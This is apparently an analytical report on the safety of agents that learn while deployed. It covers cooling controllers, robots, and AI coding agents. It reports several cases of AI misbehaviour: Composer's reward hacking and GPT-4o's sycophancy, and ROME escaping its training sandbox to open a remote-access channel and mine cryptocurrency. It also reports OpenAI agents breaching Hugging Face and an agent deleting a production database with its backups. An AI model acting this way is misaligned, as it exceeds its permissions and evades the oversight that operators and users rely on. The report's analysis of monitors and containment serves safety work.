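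In Cursor's own examples, too, monitoring deserves more credit than users for catching problems. Staff monitoring caught the excess questions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* shows that monitoring also works in simulators. In one type of simulated task, the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. It found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another case, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a software interface. Both workarounds could earn a high score, and automated monitoring tools found them without any user complaints.

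### What release tests can miss

The tests before each release include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the median task has a description of only 390 characters but requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. The tests therefore resemble real requests, and they also measure code quality and how the agent interacts with the user.

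Testing each version can still miss a gradual drift. Suppose the tests compare each version only with the one before, and the rate of editing falls by 1% with each release, too little to count as a significant regression. After 20 releases, or just over four days, the rate has fallen by 18%. Comparing every new version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline. Jackson and colleagues do not say which comparison Cursor uses, or whether it can automatically return to an earlier version after a bad release.

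Release tests also measure only average behaviour, so a model that passes may still take a harmful action on a request the tests did not include. BCOOLER, by contrast, checked each command against its limits before the plant received it.

### The GPT-4o update that early users liked

An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, is stronger evidence against relying on users' immediate reactions. OpenAI withdrew the update, which had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

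Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company followed the users' ratings and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday, OpenAI staff could see from early use and internal signals that something was wrong, and they changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Wider use helped reveal the fault, as Cursor's argument would predict, but only after everyone had received the update. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

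OpenAI updated GPT-4o periodically rather than continuously, with five major updates in about a year, so staff knew which change to suspect and had a stable version to restore. A system retrained every five hours could go through nine or ten versions between a Friday and a Sunday. Each version would probably differ less from the last, which would limit the harm from any one release but make it harder to tell when a slow shift towards flattery began.

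OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to block releases over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also gave more weight to its expert testers, who spend significant time with each new model. Such testing would be difficult to fit into a cycle of a few hours.

### Later accounts

Nearly everything known about Composer's live training comes from Cursor and Fireworks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says a deployment should document, among other things, its safeguards, its fallbacks and how its developers measured the effects. Cursor has only partly documented these. The survey also finds that production systems usually confine reinforcement learning to one narrow component, whereas Composer's live training adjusts the whole model.

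RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system, modelled on Tab's, that trains an agent on whether users accept or reject its output. *Position* (2026), a paper on continual learning, argues that deployed agents should keep learning wherever a reward is still available, and gives coding assistants as one example.

In the podcast, Cassano said that Cursor was trying to shorten its retraining cycle but would eventually have to lengthen it, because agents are taking on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on such agents only every few hours and to judge a finished result rather than a single edit. That feedback should be more informative, but a faulty version could do more work before anyone responded to it.

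It is unclear whether the live training continues. Cursor's May 2026 announcement of Composer 2.5 does not mention it. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company that August (Cursor, 2026). An outage notice in outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) shows that Composer 2.5 was still in service on 5 November. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build at the end of that month.

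## A coding agent that left its sandbox during training

Cursor deliberately trains Composer on real users, but the developers of ROME, another coding agent, meant it to practise inside sandboxes, closed computing environments intended to contain an agent's actions. During training, a cloud firewall flagged attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers traced both to the agent, although no task included instructions to do either.

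Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) disclose the incident in two paragraphs of *Let It Flow*, a long technical report on how they built ROME, an open-source language model with 30 billion parameters. The developers belong to teams affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud-computing company. Few people noticed the passage until March 2026, when the founder of another AI company drew attention to it on X, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

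Nearly all later accounts rest on those two paragraphs. Even the entry in the OECD's incident database, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, adds no independent evidence. Its machine-generated explanation of why the case counts as an incident is about other events, including a lawsuit over a chatbot.

### A sandbox made of real computers

In each training attempt, ROME received a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a computing environment to work in. It wrote a command, received the result, and repeated this until it finished. Unit tests, small programs that check whether code does what it should, then determined the reward. Like Composer, ROME explored through the randomness in its output.

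The sandbox system, ROCK, can run tens of thousands of environments at once. Each task has its own sandbox, so an agent that crashes or damages its files does not disturb other tasks. A separate program controls each sandbox's outgoing network traffic according to a policy, but *Let It Flow* does not say what the policies permitted when the incident happened.

A sandbox carries out an agent's actions, whereas a simulator only calculates their results. The agent's commands run on real processors and can reach real machines elsewhere if the network lets them through. ROME's exploration was live in this sense, even though the agent was still in training.

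### The firewall alarms

The first warning came early one morning from Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which monitored traffic from the training servers. The team initially suspected an ordinary security problem, either misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an outside attacker. But the alarms recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the alarms with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the logs showed the agent starting the commands that led to the traffic. In the most serious case, the agent opened a remote-access channel from a cloud server to an outside address. It also used some of the graphics processors reserved for training to mine cryptocurrency.

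In a system this large, a match in time between a firewall alarm and an agent's activity would be weak evidence by itself that the agent caused the alarm. If 10,000 sandboxes are active and each runs code a tenth of the time, about 1,000 agents are running code at any moment, so every alarm will coincide with some agent's activity, whatever its cause. Tracing an alarm to an agent would require the firewall to identify the server or sandbox and the logs to show what happened there. *Let It Flow* reports that the logs showed this but does not reproduce them.

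The firewall was useful because it was independent of the training program. It monitored network traffic and did not rely on information about what the agent was trying to do. An accelerator's protection system similarly measures lost beam, but it also turns the beam off. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that alarms went off and ROME "was stopped", whereas the developers describe alarms that recurred over several runs and a remote-access channel that the agent both opened and used. The firewall detected at least some of these acts but did not prevent them.

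### Why the training curves gave no warning

Developers usually track training by plotting measures such as average reward and the share of tasks solved. The ROME team got no warning from these plots. The published reward is positive only if the agent's work passes all the unit tests, so an agent that fixes a program and also mines cryptocurrency gets the same reward as one that only fixes the program. Mining would have left less computing power for training, but training can slow down for many ordinary reasons.

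Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the behaviour did not appear during training. This seems to be a misreading. The developers say the behaviour did occur during training, but that something other than the training curves revealed it first.

The fault therefore differs from Composer's habit of asking questions instead of making risky edits, which changed a rate that Cursor was monitoring. Even the most precise measure of ROME's success on its tasks would not have detected an act that left the test results unchanged.

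### How often it happened, and whether reward encouraged it

*Let It Flow* does not report how many attempts there were or how many set off alarms. It does say that the developers trained ROME on more than a million recorded attempts, many of them by other models. If one attempt in 100,000 included an unauthorised connection, a million attempts would include about ten, enough to set off repeated alarms. Behaviour that occurred in one attempt in a hundred could also have set off the same alarms.

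It is also unclear whether training made the behaviour more common. The developers write that it emerged under reinforcement learning, which could mean that the reward encouraged it or only that it happened during training.

Their training formula helps to separate the two. It divides an attempt into steps, most of which end with the use of a tool, and gives each step the weight

G = γ^Δ × R,

where R is the final reward, Δ is the number of steps that come after this one, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. A larger weight makes the agent more likely to repeat the step.

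Suppose γ is 0.95, a successful attempt earns 1, and the agent needs five more useful steps. If it takes the first one now, four steps follow, so that step gets a weight of 0.95⁴, about 0.81. If it first makes an unrelated network connection, all five useful steps still follow, so the connection gets a weight of 0.95⁵, about 0.77. Both weights are positive, so one successful attempt can make the connection more likely. But over many attempts, each success reinforces the useful step more than the connection, which should slowly become rarer.

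This assumes that the connection has no effect on the tests. If it helped the agent to pass them, the reward would have encouraged it. The developers say that the acts were not necessary for the tasks, but something unnecessary can still help. Comparing the pass rates of attempts with and without such acts would largely settle the question, and the team has not published this comparison. It did find no clear pattern in when the alarms occurred. If the reward had been strongly reinforcing the acts, they should have become more frequent as training went on. (The runs that set off the alarms may also have used an earlier version of the formula.)

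Data filtering could have weakened any correction. The training program discarded attempts spoiled by faults such as failed connections to outside services or repeated invalid tool calls. If it misclassified a blocked connection as one of these faults, it would have discarded the attempt, and the agent would have learned nothing from it. Composer learned to issue broken tool calls because of a similar filter.

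*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) provides some evidence on whether this kind of training generally makes models seek resources or access. It used 76 tasks to test successive versions of another language model, OLMo-3, which was trained partly on rewards that a program can check. After 200 steps of this training, the model showed such behaviour on 22 tasks where it had not done so before reinforcement learning and related training began. The behaviour then declined, and the final model showed less of it than the starting one. This is evidence against a steady increase under reinforcement learning, but a developer who tests only the finished model could miss a temporary rise during training, when the agent is already running commands on real computers.

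### What "instrumental" could mean

The developers call the acts "instrumental side effects" of tool use under optimisation, without defining the phrase. In AI safety, an instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Money, computing power and access help with many goals, so some researchers expect capable agents to seek them whatever their task, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

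Semafor connects the incident with that idea. The Block goes further, saying the agent apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it finish its tasks. The developers report no such reasoning. The LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* attributed the same motive to the agent, and commenters objected. One pointed out that "instrumental" could just mean that the acts were by-products of other steps.

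Training is unlikely to have taught the agent to seek money, because its reward depended on passing unit tests and cryptocurrency would not help it pass them. The developers also kept the test files out of the sandbox until the agent had finished, and mining took processors away from training. The agent could still have been mistaken about what would help, or have lost track of its task. Live Science suggests that its training data may have included material on mining, which would explain how it knew about mining but not why it started.

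The text the agent wrote before each command would be the most useful evidence of what it was trying to do, but none of it is public. It could show whether the agent mentioned money, misread an instruction or followed text it had found in a file. It might not reveal the real cause, because a language model's stated reasoning can be incomplete or wrong.

### Other possible culprits

ROME may not have been the model responsible. A commenter on LessWrong noticed that the report describes the incident in its section on preparing data, before the section on training. The developers used stronger models, including Claude and a larger Qwen model, to produce example attempts for ROME to learn from, and one of these teacher models could have caused the alarms. However, the developers also refer to "RL traces" and say that the behaviour arose during repeated reinforcement learning. The wording does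 not rule out either reading. If a teacher model was responsible, ROME's reward cannot have caused the behaviour, but the sandbox still failed to contain an agent.

Another possible explanation is that the agent installed a malicious software package, as a commenter suggested in a thread on *sfv's Shortform*. The commenter argued that remote access from outside is of little use to an agent already working inside the cloud, but very useful to an attacker who wants to mine cryptocurrency there.

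A contaminated package is the strongest alternative explanation, because it fits much of the published evidence. Even if the agent had only meant to install an ordinary tool, the logs would show it starting a command, and suspicious traffic would follow. The developers first considered an outside attack and later attributed the acts to the agent, but they do not say how they ruled out a contaminated package. If one was responsible, the alarms should have clustered in tasks that used it. The developers report no pattern in when the alarms occurred and do not say which tasks they came from.

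A third account comes from a post on X that a participant in the LessWrong discussion presented as Alibaba's reply. It conflicts with the technical report on several points:

| | *Let It Flow* | Post on X |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Did not ask for or require mining | A security audit of a server with unusual processor use |
| Mining | Used real computing capacity and raised costs | A simulated miner, as an example of a suspicious process |
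| Containment | Outside the intended sandbox | Inside a strictly isolated sandbox, with no outside effects |
| Detection | Alarms over several runs, at first blamed on other causes | Caught immediately |

The post would make the mining much easier to explain, since an agent investigating suspicious processes might create one to study. But it does not explain the remote-access channel, and it may describe a different event. The post's origin is also uncertain, and Alibaba and the research team did not immediately answer questions from The Block or Axios.

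Some readers doubted the story because a detection program classified the passage as AI-written. That classification is a reason to want the original logs, but people also use language models to write up real events.

The alarms and the unauthorised traffic probably happened, since the developers had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing security failure. An agent plausibly started the traffic, but the claim that reinforcement learning taught it to do so has much less support.

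### New training data, but no published safety results

After the incident, the team analysed its logs and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, failures to respect boundaries, and behaviour that people could not trust or audit. It then built training tasks with traps. In some, an agent editing code could take a shortcut by changing protected system files. Other traps were in the agent's instructions, the files it was working on or the tools it used. For each task, the team produced an example of an agent finishing the work safely, for use in later training.

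*Let It Flow* does not measure whether this worked. Its tests cover coding, tool use and general tasks, and ROME solved 57.4% of the problems on one well-known coding benchmark. The paper does not report the rate of unauthorised connections before and after the new training, or a score on the trap tasks. It also does not describe a penalty in the reward for crossing a boundary.

Press accounts, including Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, say that the researchers also tightened the agent's restrictions. But the technical report does not describe any change to the sandbox or firewall after the incident, and it describes ROCK's network controls without saying which were already in place. We therefore cannot tell whether the acts stopped or, if they did, whether better training or tighter containment stopped them.

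The two remedies would also protect against different things. Safe examples can make an agent less likely to attempt a forbidden connection, but they cannot guarantee that it never will. A network rule blocks the connection whatever the agent intends. It would also block forbidden connections from a malicious package that the agent had installed by accident.

### Openings that a sandbox needs

A completely sealed sandbox would be safer, but coding agents often need software packages, web pages or other services. Some of the ROME team's candidate tasks relied on outside services, and the team removed those that gave unreliable results because of rate limits or blocked addresses. Every permitted service is a possible way out, so a sandbox's security depends partly on software that was not designed for containment.

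In 2026, OpenAI's agents used one such service, a tool for storing software packages, as an improvised message board, and later exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They then ran their own code on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day before OpenAI acknowledged its model's role in that breach, it had described another model that escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

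These later cases make the ROME team's account more believable, but they do not show what happened on Alibaba's servers. They also suggest that detecting signs of an escape does not ensure a quick response. OpenAI later concluded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and the ROME team already had its first alarms while it was still looking for an outside attacker or a misconfigured firewall.

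## Safeguards and incidents across the cases

The table below compares the nine cases. "None" under the worst reported event means only that nobody reported one.

| Case | How actions were limited | What took over on failure | How fast feedback came | Worst reported event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google server floor | A range for each fan and valve, and a cap on each change | Nothing described | 30 seconds | None | Google's researchers |
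| Chiller plants | Limits on commands, and a filter on forecast results | Conventional rules | 5 minutes | Broken limits, about as often as under the old rules | The developers |
| Chemical column | Fixed rules on commands, and interlocks | Conventional control, at the operators' request | Not published | None, though operators asked to stop it | Yokogawa and its customer |
| Chinese data centre | Averaged commands, and only some cooling units at first | Unclear | 5 minutes | None | The developers |
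| Particle accelerators | Small steps, and sometimes forecasts of beam loss | A protection system that cuts the beam | Microseconds to a minute | Beam interruptions | The laboratories' researchers |
| Robots, car and drone | Limits on joints, power and space | A recovery controller, a safety driver or nothing | Fractions of a second | A broken leg, thousands of intended drone crashes and staff with back pain | The research teams |
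| RAX | Checks on workspace, joints and self-collision | An operator who could stop the robot | After each movement | Collisions with a cabinet and a camera | Huang and colleagues, partly from the agent's notes |
| Composer | Tests before each release | Unclear | Within an hour | Broken tool calls and avoidance of hard edits | Cursor |
| ROME | A sandbox and network rules | Nothing described | After each attempt | Cryptocurrency mining and an unauthorised remote-access channel | The developers |

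### What the industrial cases have in common

In the first four cases, each agent controlled a known list of fans, valves or setpoints. Engineers knew, mostly from past operation, roughly how far each of these could safely move. At the chiller plants and the chemical column, a separate system also checked what the agent did, and a conventional controller could take over. Conditions changed over minutes, so there was usually time for the check and the takeover.

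These features occurred together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. No one described a fallback controller for the server floor, and the chiller plants sometimes broke their limits without reported harm, which suggests that slow dynamics did much to prevent harm. Owners are also more likely to let an agent learn on a plant where mistakes do little damage, so the clean records may be due as much to the choice of plant as to the safeguards.

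Accelerators have fast dynamics, but operators can make one safe by turning off the beam. Robots are harder to make safe. Engineers know the limits of a robot's few joints, but the result of a movement also depends on the floor, the furniture and anyone standing nearby. A walking robot's fallback controller also has to step in before the robot falls. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes robots that learned to assemble parts or walk on real hardware in an hour or less, but concludes that safe exploration requires human oversight and physical safeguards.

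Nobody could list all the actions available to the language-model agents. RAX kept a separate check and a safe way to stop, and BCOOLER made one decision every five minutes, but Composer and ROME act on computers, where serious damage can happen in seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. The agent ran in Cursor's editor but used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, not Composer. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage for a rental-management platform.

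The PocketOS agent was doing ordinary work, so this was not an exploration accident. The case also differs from the industrial ones in that the agent could delete the backups, which should have been the fallback, along with the database. By contrast, none of BCOOLER's 12 settings could disable the rules that took over from it.

### A check from outside the nine cases

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* covers deployments in areas such as advertising, pricing, inventory and video compression. It finds that applications with little data typically have narrow, heavily constrained actions. A bidding system at Meta learned from more than a billion logged steps, while BCOOLER collected about ten thousand examples a month.

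Many of the systems with more data also limit what their agents can do. Alibaba's inventory agent chooses only the quantity to order. A video-compression agent that has run on some YouTube traffic picks one of 256 settings for each frame. Such limits can also serve purposes other than safety. A Chinese hotel chain reduced its agent's action to a single discount so that managers would accept it.

The survey therefore supports the pattern, but it is not a fully independent check. Its two main examples of small data sets are BCOOLER, which is already one of the nine cases, and InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with tens of thousands of human-labelled prompts. InstructGPT's range of possible answers is wide, which OpenAI could tolerate because the model finished its reinforcement learning before it was released to users.

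The survey also supports the point about selection. It leaves robotics to other surveys, and it found no confirmed deployments in healthcare or macroeconomic policy. It attributes such gaps partly to the difficulty of experimenting cheaply or safely on live decisions. Live learning seems most common where a bad decision costs a little money, although the survey notes that an under-trained bidding agent can lose millions within hours.

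### Kinds of failure

The reported failures fall into five kinds:

- Physical damage: a leg of the Open Ant broke, and RAX's robots hit a cabinet and a camera. Nobody reported damaged equipment in the industrial cases or at the accelerators.
- Wrongly specified limits: some of BCOOLER's limits contradicted each other. At the Paul Scherrer Institute, a tuning program with no safety margin tripped the protection system. RAX had no rule about the space that a turning robot sweeps.
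- Faulty sensing: two temperature sensors disagreed at one of the Trane plants, and a collision moved a camera whose old position RAX's system kept reporting.
- Reward hacking: Composer learned to issue broken tool calls and to ask unnecessary questions.
- Action outside the intended boundary: ROME, or possibly another model its developers were using, reached outside its sandbox.

Wrong limits and faulty sensors would also mislead a controller that doesn't learn, but a learning agent is more likely to exploit them. Physical damage was obvious to anyone nearby, but people found most of the other failures by checking the agent's behaviour against an independent source, such as the old controller, a second sensor or a firewall.

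Learning also creates a sensing problem that a fixed controller doesn't have. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports on an agent that heated a 1920s house in Indiana for a month and updated itself every night. Each hour, it sent a temperature setting to the thermostat over the internet. If a setting is lost, a fixed controller may perform poorly for that hour, but a learning agent may also record a request for heat that left the house cold and wrongly learn that heating has little effect. The researchers recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the result for training.

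The thermostat caused a second problem in the same trial. It relied on its own sensor, whose reading often reached the target temperature before that of the agent's sensor, so it stopped the heating early and biased the agent's data. Some of the agent's estimates also became physically unrealistic, including one that implied sunlight cooled the house. The agent still saved energy, partly because its model had the basic physics of heat flow built in, which kept its behaviour within reasonable bounds.

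### What developers count

The house trial is unusual because the researchers counted its problems. The occupants reported discomfort three times in 30 days. Failures in outside services or measuring equipment interrupted the agent five times, for about seven days in total, and each took half a day to two days of work to fix.

The first of the three complaints came on the second day, when the temperature dropped and the agent quickly adjusted. The other two came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that hour. The main safety limit was a ban on settings below 17 °C, which a program enforced before sending each command. No setting violated that limit, so a count of violations would have missed all three complaints.

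Few projects publish even these counts, and none are available for BCOOLER, the Yokkaichi column, CERN's agents or ROME. Lademann and colleagues report an average temperature shortfall of 3.5 degrees in the German factory, but not how often the fallback controller took over. That average could come from a steady small shortfall or from a few serious ones.

Robotics researchers do somewhat better. Google's team reported its walking robot's falls and time under recovery control. *SEVI* (2026) tracks how often a recovery policy had to intervene while a robot learned to insert a USB plug. The rate declined during training, and after 175 minutes the robot succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 69% for an older method. Tracking interventions is useful because two robots with the same final success rate may have needed very different amounts of help during training.

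In every row of the table, the people who reported the results had also built, tested or sold the system. They know it best, but they also have reasons to emphasise success. Research on heating and cooling shows this effect on a larger scale. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on tests in real buildings. All 104 reported benefits, but only 13 reported the costs of deployment and operation or discussed related challenges. The review also covers predictive control and did not set out to count accidents, but if most papers leave out these costs, they probably leave out many near misses too.

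Khabbazi and colleagues also found that 71% of the papers used methods that may make their savings unreliable. In commercial buildings, average energy savings were 27% when the controller ran only part of the building and 13% when it ran all of it. One likely reason is that heat leaks in from neighbouring rooms, whose heating energy the study does not count. Tests shorter than a week also tended to show larger savings. The review recommends at least seven days, and ideally a month. BCOOLER's trials lasted three months, but the tests with all units under control at the Chinese data centre lasted only a day or two.

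Real-world tests are rare. The 104 papers make up about 4% of the 2,892 that the review found on these methods. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies had applied reinforcement learning in real buildings. A low number of known accidents is therefore partly due to how little live exploration has taken place.

### Injuries in incident databases

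Public incident databases should in principle cover some of what the papers omit. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the two best known. The AI Incident Database includes alleged near harm as well as harm, and the OECD's monitor has a separate category for hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses would therefore qualify for either.

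Physical harm that these databases attribute to live exploration is hard to find. The closest entries in the OECD's monitor involve humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree:

- The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) describes violent, uncontrolled movements during a test that endangered workers. It blames badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance the robot.
- The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) concerns a robot that was copying a person's movements.
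- The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that a robot performing martial arts at a museum kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth.

None of these entries mentions a robot trying actions to learn from them. The girl's injury is the most serious of the three, and it happened during a performance. The H1 case is the most ambiguous, because engineers might have been training or tuning the robot at the time. The OECD's explanation is machine-generated, and its claim that AI was involved is based on descriptions of the robot's behaviour, so it is poor evidence about how the software worked.

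The lack of an entry is weak evidence that such harm has not occurred. The OECD's monitor collects clusters of news articles, and a journalist who sees a robot kick someone cannot tell whether it was exploring. Laboratory accidents and plant faults often get no coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The press also covered ROME's incident well after the developers disclosed it.

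Company filings do not fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* compares incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator, so it leaves out private companies. When an incident matches a filing, the match shows only that the company disclosed that type of risk, not that it described the incident.

No single reporting duty seems to cover all nine cases either, since they took place in several countries and under different industries' rules. Workplace safety laws may require an employer to report a serious injury, but probably not a robot that hits a cabinet. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but this would not cover most cooling controllers. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting processes are insufficient for understanding incidents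 with AI agents. They want structured information that would help investigators find the cause, such as the user's prompts. For a learning agent, it would also help to know which version of the policy was running and whether the action was exploratory.

### Two thousand hours without a violation

The agent at the Chinese data centre ran for more than 2,000 hours with no reported violations. Suppose that each hour carries the same chance r of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of none in n hours is then (1 − r)^n. The largest r that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

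(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,000 hours, the 95% upper confidence bound is 3/2,000 violations per hour, which is about one every 667 hours, or 13 in a year of continuous operation. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record alone cannot show this. To bring the bound down to one violation a year, the agent would need three years without any, or about 26,000 hours.

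Real hours are not independent, because a hot afternoon or a broken pump affects many in a row. If violations came in whole days, the two thousand hours would amount to about 83 days, and the upper bound on bad days would be 3/83, or one in 28. Up to 3.6% of hours could then be in violation, compared with 0.15% in the first calculation. The evidence is weaker still if the two rooms ran at the same time and shared weather and a water supply.

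The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. A new type of server, a chiller failure or a retrained policy can change r, and the earlier test hours are then weaker evidence. This is a particular problem for agents that keep learning. BCOOLER changed every day and Composer changed every few hours, so no single version built up a long record.

Finally, the rule requires a count of all violations, but the published record includes only those that somebody noticed and reported. If sensors and staff catch half of all violations, the bound doubles to one in 333 hours. The chemical column at Yokkaichi has a much longer record, with more than four years without a model-related problem. By the same rule, the bound there is about one problem every 16 months, if the companies noticed every problem and correctly judged whether the model had caused it.

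## Which safeguards carry over to agents with open-ended actions

Seven conditions, listed in the table below, made live exploration tolerable in most of the industrial cases.

Fewer of these conditions hold for a hypothetical agent that manages a company's cloud accounts, the rented servers, databases and storage that the company's software runs on. Staff ask the agent to fix faults and cut costs. It issues commands, writes scripts, and keeps notes on what worked, as RAX does. Its supplier also retrains the underlying model on customers' reactions, as Cursor did with Composer. The table compares this agent with a chiller controller that, like BCOOLER, has 12 settings.

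| Condition | Chiller controller | Cloud agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that engineers can list | 12 settings, each with a range | Any command or script | No, unless the company restricts the agent to a menu |
| Measurable harm | Temperatures and power use | Outages and costs, but not most security holes | Partly |
| Independent limiter | The building's control system | The cloud provider's permission system | Can be engineered |
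| Fallback controller | Conventional rules | Older scripts and on-call staff | Can be engineered for routine work |
| Reversible effects | Water that is too warm can be cooled again | Restarts and code changes, but not emails | For some actions only |
| Quick feedback | Minutes | Seconds for a crash, perhaps months for a leak | Not for hidden faults |
| Damage confined to one site | One plant | Every customer, if the shared model changes | Can be engineered in part |

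### An action constraint on the cloud agent

BCOOLER also had too many possible commands to list, since even ten positions for each of its 12 settings would give a trillion combinations. But every command set the same 12 things, so engineers could write limits for them, and a program could check each command against those limits before it was sent. The cloud agent's commands, by contrast, have no fixed form, and one script can chain hundreds of them.

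Permissions can restore some of this control. The company could let the agent read logs and restart or resize servers, but not delete backups or change anyone's access. The provider's system would then block any forbidden command the model issued, as RAX's backend did.

A permitted command can still do harm. Shrinking a database may be sensible in a quiet month but stop all sales on the busiest day of the year, so the right limit depends on what the database is for. Permissions can also be harmful in combination. If an agent may copy files between folders, and may make a folder public so that the website can show the company's logo, it can publish the customer records by copying them into the public folder.

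The limiter is software, and a capable agent may find a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did through their package-storage tool. BCOOLER couldn't do this because its actions were limited to 12 settings.

What the agent has learned can also turn a permitted command into a harmful one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, distinguishes permission to store information from authority to act on it. Suppose one team tells the cloud agent that it can delete servers labelled "test" after a week, and the agent saves this as a rule. Another team runs the payroll on a server with that label. The rule was correct when the agent saved it, but applying it to the second team could delete the payroll server. Chen and colleagues argue that success on one task is evidence that a lesson is useful, but not permission to use it elsewhere. The company could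 have the agent record which team and period each lesson applies to, but a program outside the model would have to enforce those limits.

Limiting the agent to a short list of approved operations would avoid many of these problems, but it would also prevent the agent from handling unforeseen faults, which is probably what the company bought it to do.

### A fallback controller

When BCOOLER was removed from control, the building's conventional rules could take over. The water might be too warm, but the pipes and chillers had not changed. For the cloud agent, a fallback would mean revoking its access and returning routine work to the company's older scripts and staff. By then, the agent may have renamed servers or moved databases, so the old scripts may no longer work. Cutting it off halfway through a move could also leave data split between two places, just as stopping a walking robot mid-step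 can make it fall.

The company can prepare for this in three ways:

- Require the agent to divide long jobs into stages, each of which leaves the system in working order.
- Keep backups, and the fallback's own passwords, in an account that the agent cannot reach, unlike the backups at PocketOS.
- Return control to the old scripts regularly, to check that they still work. BCOOLER's trials did this every other day because of their design.

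Even so, the fallback would cover only work that the scripts or staff could already do. If the agent had built a system that nobody on staff understood, an engineer would have to learn how it worked during the emergency.

### A cap on the rate of change

The cloud agent could have a cap like the one on Google's server floor, but on the number of servers it changes per hour. If the cap is r servers per hour and staff need t hours to notice a fault and stop the agent, it can change at most r × t servers in that time.

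Suppose the company has 2,000 servers and the agent can change ten per second. Without a cap, a faulty script could change all of them in 200 seconds. With a cap of 120 servers an hour and a response time of half an hour, it could change 60, or 3%, before the response.

This safeguard is useful and easy to add, but it counts commands without measuring their effects. Changing a fan's setting by a few points alters the airflow slightly, whereas deleting one encryption key can make every file that depends on it unreadable. The accelerator methods relied on a similar assumption, that nearby settings give similar results. This isn't true of commands, because one wrong character can cause a different folder to be deleted. The company would therefore also need to identify the most destructive commands and require a person to approve them, which brings back the problem of listing actions.

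### Faults that appear late or everywhere at once

Outages and bills are easy to measure, but they don't reveal a storage folder mistakenly made public, because it works as well as a private one and costs the same. The company may learn of the mistake only when someone steals the data. Until then, every job that made a folder public counts as a success, and the agent may learn to repeat the mistake. Similarly, the agent's actions on the network did not affect ROME's reward.

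When an agent learns something wrong, how far the error spreads depends on where it is stored. Notes in one company's files affect only that company's agent, and staff can read them to find the error. A change to the shared model's weights affects every customer, and nobody can find the error by reading the weights.

The supplier can try each new version on a few customers first, but a small trial will probably miss a rare fault. Suppose 1,000 companies use the agent, and a new version causes each company a serious fault once every 500 days on average. A three-day trial with ten companies has about a 6% chance of revealing the fault. After a full release, it would occur about twice a day across all the companies. The ten companies would have to test the version for about 150 days to have a 95% chance of catching the fault before release. If the supplier released a version every five hours,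 as Cursor sometimes did, a five-hour trial with the same ten companies would have about a 0.4% chance of catching it.

### The case for learning from experience

Language-model agents also have the advantage of general knowledge, which cooling controllers lacked. A model that has read technical manuals can predict, without trying it, that deleting a database is dangerous. RAX's agent used this kind of knowledge when it spent a long time measuring an air fryer before touching it.

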